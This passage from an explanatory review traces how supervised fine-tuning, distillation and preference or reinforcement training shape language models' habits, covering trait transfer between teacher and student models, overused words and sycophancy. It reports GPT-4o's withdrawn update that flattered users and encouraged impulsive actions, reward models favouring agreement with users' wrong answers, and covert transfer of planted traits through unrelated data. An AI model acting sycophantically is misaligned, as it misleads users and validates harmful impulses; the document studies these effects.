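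Students trained on these answers took on some of their teacher's disposition. In a test where a model must choose between its business objective and avoiding harm to people, a Qwen2.5 7B student avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used Mistral teachers, and Granite then showed little difference. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on two tests of refusing harmful requests, so it did not make the students safer or less safe in general.

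Part of the signal was in ordinary-looking words, at the roughly 2% of positions in the answers where the two teachers would have picked different next tokens. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the loss, the gap between the two students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect. Later preference optimisation made students avoid harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than a student of the unmodified teacher.

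These results make it plausible that imitation can pass on the effects of reinforcement learning from one model to another. The similarity between Gemini's SFT-only and production models shows that the later stages added little to the measured behaviours, but an earlier model's reinforcement learning could still have influenced them through the SFT answers.

### How a student takes after its teacher

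Distillation from one company's models into another's has been common since the first open assistants. Both datasets in the Value Drifts experiment contain answers from OpenAI models. When Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on WildChat, they were in effect training Meta's and Alibaba's models to answer like GPT-3.5. As a result, both models were neutral on contested questions.

Students copy more than their teachers' opinions. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students that learned from different teachers on identical prompts, and reports that a student's written reasoning was about as long as its teacher's. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. The student had copied its teacher's short reasoning without the skill that made it work. In one task, it was supposed to answer as a grumpy neighbour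 called Mervin, but after reasoning briefly it dealt with the practical question and ignored the character.

Student models also pick up their teachers' habits of conversation and work. In *Asking Back* (2026), a Llama teacher was given a planted habit of qualifying its replies according to what the user seemed to want. Students from three separately pretrained model families all showed the habit more often than is normal for their family, though to different degrees. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The agent used the full range of Claude's actions but varied them less.

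Sentence structure may be the most durable trace a teacher model leaves. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SCOUT, that replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech. It then compares a student's counts with those of possible teachers, adjusting for how typical each teacher's writing is.

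They tested SCOUT on two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and on twelve later versions that other groups had made from them. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new R1 answers. SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve, on both mathematics and conversation, and correctly found no link to R1 in the two original Qwen base models.

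Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen public training histories, with five different teachers, one checkpoint at a time. In every one, the student's syntax moved towards the teacher's during SFT. It was still closer than at the start after each later stage, including preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The evidence that SFT is the source of this part of a behavioural profile is therefore fairly direct, and it covers far more than one company's models.

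The algorithm used for distillation also matters. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gave a teacher the instruction to speak only Spanish while it taught a student to answer science questions. In most set-ups the student began to answer in Spanish too. It did not when it wrote its own text and the loss was the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵥ pₛ(v) log [pₛ(v) / pₜ(v)],

where pₛ(v) and pₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to the next token v. This loss is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely. It is small when the student keeps to one kind of answer that the teacher accepts, even if the teacher would have preferred another.

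Students also write their own text in the on-policy distillation of the 2026 recipes, but this training can still pass on the teacher's manner along with its skill. When Tang and Yen used it with a reverse-KL loss, the students picked up the teacher's attitude to harm. The gap was 7 percentage points for Qwen and 9 for Granite, smaller than after training on the teachers' own text, although the questions were different.

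### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers instructed a teacher model to be, for example, obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. The researchers found the effect with GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 class and Qwen2.5 7B.

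In the original experiments, the transfer largely depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why this could matter. Suppose both start from the same weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the outputs of the two models then differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

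Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's training step can't point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. When the two models start from different weights, the difference between them is no longer a small Δ, so the argument doesn't guarantee this.

Later experiments confirm that a shared base helps, but most find that it isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences that Qwen2.5 7B had written under an instruction to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

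*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated the factors that "the same base" normally includes. It used Pythia, a set of small models that exist in several versions with different initial weights or a different order of training data. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much that probability typically rose in those cases.

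| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

The effect was far above chance in every row, but it was many times larger when the teacher and student were the same model. The frequencies of the numbers explain part of the effect. Tang and colleagues made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the frequencies that the biased teacher had used. These sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must usually matter as well.

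*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to the small updates that LoRA adds. Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia when they trained all the weights, which is evidence against that explanation, at least for that model.

Copying a teacher's skills may depend more on sharing its base model than copying its preferences does. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on a Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions, where the teacher was good at counting letters. In the most effective set-up, a student with the same base reached 59.8% accuracy at letter counting, about 32 percentage points above the base model. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

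Google DeepMind treated its result as evidence against subliminal learning, because traits transferred even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The later experiments weaken that argument because they found some transfer between models with different starting points. But the effects across models were small in the experiments with numbers, and Google DeepMind's student models were trained on full answers to ordinary prompts, which can carry a trait in many more obvious ways than a list of numbers can.

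### Why model families are not independent cases

People often support a claim about training recipes by pointing out that the same pattern appears in several model families. This is good evidence only if the families did not get the pattern from one another.

Suppose six model families have gone through RLHF and all six hedge more than human writers. If RLHF had no effect, and each family were equally likely to hedge more or less than people do, the chance of this result would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Now suppose four of the six had learned from the same teacher model's answers and copied its hedging. Those four would count as one case, so there would be only three independent cases, and the chance would be (1/2)³, or 12.5%. The same six measurements would then be much weaker evidence that RLHF increases hedging.

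Fine-tuning on other models' answers is well documented among open models. Jang and colleagues note that OLMo 2's fine-tuning used answers from GPT-4o, and that Dream-7B's instruction data included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, as described earlier, was trained using models from four other developers. Training on other models' answers can also make related models differ, as with the two copies of Qwen2.5 that Sun and colleagues trained on different models' replies.

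This affects a finding from the largest comparison of models with people, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the choice a participant made. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions.

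The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every comparison. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models, and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions but consistent, and they were largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' accuracy had fallen too, so overconfidence can't be the only reason they do worse. A model that was only too sure of one answer would do worse because people vary, but its top choice should still match the most common human choice as often as before.

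The gap has grown in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that changes in post-training are widening it. Some of the figures may be too low, because some base models, such as Qwen2.5's, had already been trained on instruction data.

These are matched pairs, so they support the claim that post-training as a whole made each of these models less like people. They don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the released models had usually also gone through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from some of the same experiments, predicted people better than its base model did (d = 0.28), even on tasks that were not in its training data. The behaviour shown in the training examples therefore seems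 to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

The three families may not be three independent confirmations. Olmo 3's SFT used answers from R1 and from QwQ-32B, which is a Qwen model. If Qwen's post-training made its answers less like human choices, Olmo could have picked up part of that change. Each pair would still show a real effect of its own recipe, but Olmo's effect would be partly copied from Qwen's.

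Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found a similar agreement in style. They gave models from several companies the first 500 words of human texts and asked them to continue in the same manner. Most models shifted the style in the same directions, towards denser information and more explicit references. A shared type of training could explain this, and so could training on answers from the same few models.

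Using base models only partly solves the problem. Milička and colleagues point out that recent ones, such as Llama's and Mistral's, may have trained on text from other language models, since some of that text is now on the web. For a cleaner comparison, they used davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, which they likened to fallout-free steel made before the first atomic tests.

Researchers also cannot use outputs alone to rule out that a model family learned from another company's model. SCOUT compares a student only with the teachers on its list, and it is much less exact when that list includes closely related models. Jang and colleagues found that further SFT can completely hide an earlier teacher.

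## What reinforcement learning from human feedback changes

Many recipes follow supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation. In theory, this can turn a slight preference among the judges who compare responses into a strong tendency in the model.

### How comparisons become a training signal

The reward model in RLHF gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer response A to response B with probability

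σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as well as possible.

Training then adjusts the main model, π, to maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

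Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The second term penalizes drift away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this term is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem to study how behaviour changes. With β as defined above (theirs is the inverse), the best possible model is

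π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

DPO uses this solution to avoid training a reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

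−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, DPO and RLHF would reach the same solution. In practice, RLHF scores text that the model has just written, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, which other models may have written.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose the reference model begins a list of reasons with "Firstly" 10% of the time and "First" otherwise. When two answers are identical except for this word, judges choose the one with "Firstly" 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.1. Under the exact solution, training multiplies the odds of "Firstly" by exp(0.1/β).

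| β | Odds multiplied by | "Firstly" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94.3% |

The judges' preference is the same in every row, but when the penalty is weak, a preference that almost no one would notice in a single comparison makes the rare word the usual one. Real training does not fully reach the exact solution, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. For DPO, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) sets β at 0.1, following earlier studies.

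Training can make a word more common even if the judges don't care about the word. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential reward factor across the reference model's own responses to a prompt. If judges prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers contain "Firstly" more often, "Firstly" will become more common too. Under the same formula, a response that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability.

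### Overused words

The best-known possible effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback is chatbots' overuse of certain words in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had spiked in scientific abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so ordinary training text was an unlikely source. An online experiment on whether readers preferred abstracts with these words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve".

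Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Both versions received the first half of each of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020 and continued it. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Earlier research had listed 32 words as overused by language models, and Instruct used 28 of them more than Base did.

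Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They had Llama Instruct write many versions of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They removed versions containing "delve" and other notorious words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire such raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after quality checks. The version with more of the favoured words won 52.4% of the time.

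A preference of that size could matter, as the "Firstly" example shows, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. That test treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its average against zero instead of 50%. The standard error of that average works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split.

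The word that rose most, "nuanced", also fits the explanation badly. Raters chose the version with more favoured words 54.5% of the time in pairs without "nuanced", but 46.6% of the time when that version contained it. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out to readers. It may have become common in Llama for another reason, such as the SFT data.

### Why base and instruct models cannot settle it

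The Instruct version of Llama went through SFT and safety training as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause of overused words because they know of no evidence that the other steps produce them. But Sun and colleagues showed that SFT can give two copies of one base model clearly different styles. If the SFT responses contained "underscore" often enough, Llama could have learned to overuse the word before it was trained on any preference data.

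Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, extended the comparison to six model families. They scored a word highly when the instruct model used it more than both the base model and human authors did. The top 20 items included "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial", as well as everyday words such as "these" and "this". The pattern is therefore not limited to Llama. Ming et al. call their measure a preference shift but acknowledge that it cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference optimisation.

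A checkpoint saved after SFT can help show what later preference training changes. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a construction that readers often associate with chatbots. It became more frequent between the base and SFT checkpoints in all five model families they studied, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In the preference data for those two, the preferred answers contained the construction 14.7% and 26.5% more often, in relative terms, than the rejected ones.

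Peng and colleagues also gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in order, "not X, but Y" against "Y, not X". Where the correction was unnecessary in context, three of the five preferred the first form in 68 to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reverse. This supports a role for preference training, but use of the construction had already risen during SFT. None of this was a controlled experiment, and most of the open checkpoints still used the construction less than the human writers did. The heavy users were five commercial models, whose training stages are not public.

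*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked behaviours that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data as the model went through DPO and RLVR. These later stages strengthened some behaviours and weakened others, in no pattern that the researchers could predict, but the behaviours generally persisted.

Preference data from different companies could also strengthen a habit in one model and weaken it in another. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues this for em dashes, citing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which used none in ten essays, and an OpenAI model, which used 14 per thousand words. But the evidence that Meta's training suppressed them is slight, because the base version of Llama used only four in about 8,200 words (0.49 per thousand).

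### A study of 17 models that found no significant effect

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about human feedback. He counted 24 features, such as headings, lists, semicolons and the phrase "in conclusion", in essays by thirteen released models, then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large sample of mostly human text. On average, "in conclusion" appeared about 50 times as often in the models' essays as in the sample, and semicolons only 3% as often. He also trained four more models to test a possible remedy.

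Four base models had an instruction-tuned counterpart. The table gives the average ratio across the features, where 1 would match the baseline.

| Pair | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

Three of the four ratios more than doubled, but none of the changes is statistically significant, so Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not cause the "AI voice". The test could easily miss a real effect, because a few extreme features dominate each average. Headings alone account for more than four-fifths of OLMo Instruct's ratio, because they almost never occur in the sample of text used as its baseline. "Delve into" accounts for about three-fifths of the ratio for the Llama 3.1 8B base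 model, and the phrase's baseline comes from roughly 18 occurrences in 30 million tokens.

The pairs cannot isolate the effect of RLHF either, because the study has no SFT-only checkpoints. In the Mistral pair, the models also differ in version: the base model is 0.3 and the instruct model is 0.2.

The two lines of research also measure different things. Juzek and Ward compare individual words in Base and Instruct continuations of the same scientific abstracts. Mahapatra measures how much essays differ from a general mixture of text, averaged over 24 features: eight of layout and punctuation, and sixteen words, phrases or groups of words. A large rise in "nuanced" would not affect his result, because the word is not one of these features. Averaging also means that a rise in headings could hide a fall in some favourite phrase.

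Mahapatra's explanation is that essay prompts elicit a formal style, which has more headings and stock phrases than the average web page. This probably explains part of the distance from his baseline, but it can't explain why Base and Instruct differ in Juzek and Ward's experiment, where both continue the same abstracts.

In Mahapatra's study, the highest ratio for "delve into" came from a base model, which makes it harder to attribute the phrase to preference training. That model may have learned the phrase from AI-written pages in its pretraining data, but he did not test this. His results are good evidence that some of these habits can appear before any post-training, but weak evidence that preference training adds nothing.

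### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

A developer can search its own training process for causes that outsiders can't test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one verbal habit. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. The company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

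The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instruction explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. The company compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

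OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. As with SFT, what a model learns in one setting can spread to others. In an invented example, training might roughly triple mentions of "goblin", from 30 to about 90 per thousand answers with the instruction and from 1 to about 3 without it.

The habit then also spread through SFT, because OpenAI reused text that its models had written during reinforcement learning as SFT examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. The models had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

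OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less once the personality was gone, but its training had not changed, so the drop shows the effect of instructions.

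This is the most detailed public account of a single reward producing a habit in a commercial model. The case would be stronger with a second model trained in the same way but without that reward. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, so the case shows what a flawed reward can do in reinforcement learning, but not necessarily in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A researcher who compared GPT-5.5 before and after its own reinforcement learning might have attributed the goblins to SFT, although they were in the SFT examples because of an earlier model's reward.

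### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of a more serious problem, sycophancy. The company had finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

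The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward, so its explanation is an informed judgement by people who could see the training.

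OpenAI's tests had missed the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. User approval was also a poor check, because the new reward had trained the model to please users.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. A model trained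 with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. The conjecture fits OpenAI's account, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

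The preference for agreement need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high after RLVR. The researchers then trained 15 models with DPO, using one teacher model's answers as the preferred responses and another's as the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first teacher was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the student became, even though the training data was neutral. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models because the researchers varied the teachers. The result also fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference data has little effect on a model's stances when the two responses in each pair take similar stances.

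### Sycophancy before preference training

If sycophancy came from preference training, base models should show little of it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They gave each checkpoint a short moral dilemma and a prewritten verdict, presented as the model's own answer. In one dilemma, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the assistant's verdict is "wrong". The user then either says the action was acceptable or makes a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model abandoned its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

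In most of the training histories, models were already giving way before post-training:

- In OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate of abandoned verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix.
- In Apertus 8B, it rose from 10 points in the base model to 27 after SFT.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from its first available checkpoint.

The typical change from the base to the final model was 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B gave in less than its base did.

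Huang and Cai measured the change from the base model, whereas the doubling of OLMo's sycophancy during DPO was measured from the SFT checkpoint. The tests also differed, and a model can become more likely to agree with a user's opinion while becoming less likely to abandon a verdict it has already given. Calling both behaviors "sycophancy" makes the results seem contradictory, as though one training stage had opposite effects on the same trait.

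Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions made a model give way under pressure. Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints' responses to pressure predicted this for the final model, on a scale from 0 (they add nothing to the prediction) to 1 (they predict the final pattern perfectly). For six models that shared a base with others, the model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98. The base scored at most 0.15, and a model trained from the same base with a different recipe scored at most 0.44.

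A DPO checkpoint has an advantage in this test because it is close to the end of training and includes everything the model learned during SFT. The SFT checkpoints show how much of the pattern was present before DPO. OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 0.53 after SFT and 0.92 after DPO, so preference training changed the pattern considerably. The Think version, which shares the same base, already scored 0.89 after SFT and rose only to 0.91 after DPO.

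## What reinforcement learning without labelled data changes

RLHF and DPO favour responses that judges prefer, so they could plausibly change a model's style. RLVR mostly checks final answers, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with RLVR and no SFT, wrote at great length, often questioned its own work and mixed English with Chinese. Methods that don't use an answer key like R1-Zero's change behaviour in different ways.

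### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and a program gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of an answer is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose a model writes four answers to "What is 17 × 24?" and a program gives each answer a score of 1 if it is correct (408) and 0 if it is not.

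| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 408 | 200 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.0087 |
| B: 398 | 100 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
| C: 418 | 400 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0014 |
| D: 388 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0006 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Answer A's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, none would be above average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

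Training makes every token of answer A more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the result. If A happened to open with "Alright" or to check the sum twice, the model becomes more likely to do those things too.

The quantity that training increases, averaged over the group, is

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD_KL,

where ρᵢ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function limits ρᵢ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so the model gains nothing from a much larger change in one update. The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in RLHF. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question and set β at only 0.001. Every 400 steps it also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty did little to preserve the base model's style.

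Many versions of GRPO also divide each answer's advantage by its length, as in the last column of the table. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this encourages long wrong answers, because each token is penalised less. Each token of answer D, for example, is penalised only a tenth as much as each token of answer B.

To test the effect, Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained once with ordinary GRPO and once with a version that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Responses grew longer in both runs as the rewards rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off, and wrong answers ended up much longer than in the other run. Some of the longer reasoning credited to reinforcement learning may therefore come from a detail of the formula. It is unclear whether this affected R1-Zero,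 because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* contains no division by length.

### How R1-Zero's behaviour changed

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and used a template to instruct it to write out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for the required format, and neither reward favoured a particular way of reasoning.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became steadily longer. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "but" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Part of that increase may be due to the longer responses. In one response, the model broke off from its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and then went back over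 its steps.

The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek believes the model developed this habit on its own. But at step 8,200 the company raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may have contributed to the late rise in "wait".

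DeepSeek thinks R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. It ran a more direct test on a smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's data, by applying reinforcement learning with and without an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek used this hand-written reward to train R1, which partly explains why R1's language is more consistent than R1-Zero's.

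R1-Zero had also been trained on a good deal of reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic text in V3-Base's pretraining data, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models, as well as a lot of mathematics and code.

### What the base models already did

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base checked its own work before reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 mathematics questions in R1-Zero's template. Some of its responses already included "Aha", "wait" and attempts to verify the problem. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

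R1-Zero checked its own work more often than its base model did, though the responses in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate. Since the two models are a matched pair, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning amplified self-checking rather than created it.

The apparent gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how researchers prompt the base model. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on five sets of mathematics problems using three prompt formats, then trained it with reinforcement learning in each format. With suitable training questions, the model averaged about 40% in all three.

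| Prompt format | Accuracy before training (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | about 32 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | about 16 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | about 7 |

The measured gain from reinforcement learning was more than four times as large with R1-Zero's template as with the question alone. Much of the larger gain only restored accuracy that the model had lost because the template was unfamiliar. With Qwen's own template, training on simple school problems nearly doubled accuracy on much harder ones, which suggests that the model was learning to use skills it already had.

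### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A base model that can already solve a problem should sometimes succeed if given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with versions trained by reinforcement learning when k is large, and concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly helps models find solutions they could already produce. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from pretraining.

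In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The last column of the table describes a mixture of the two models.

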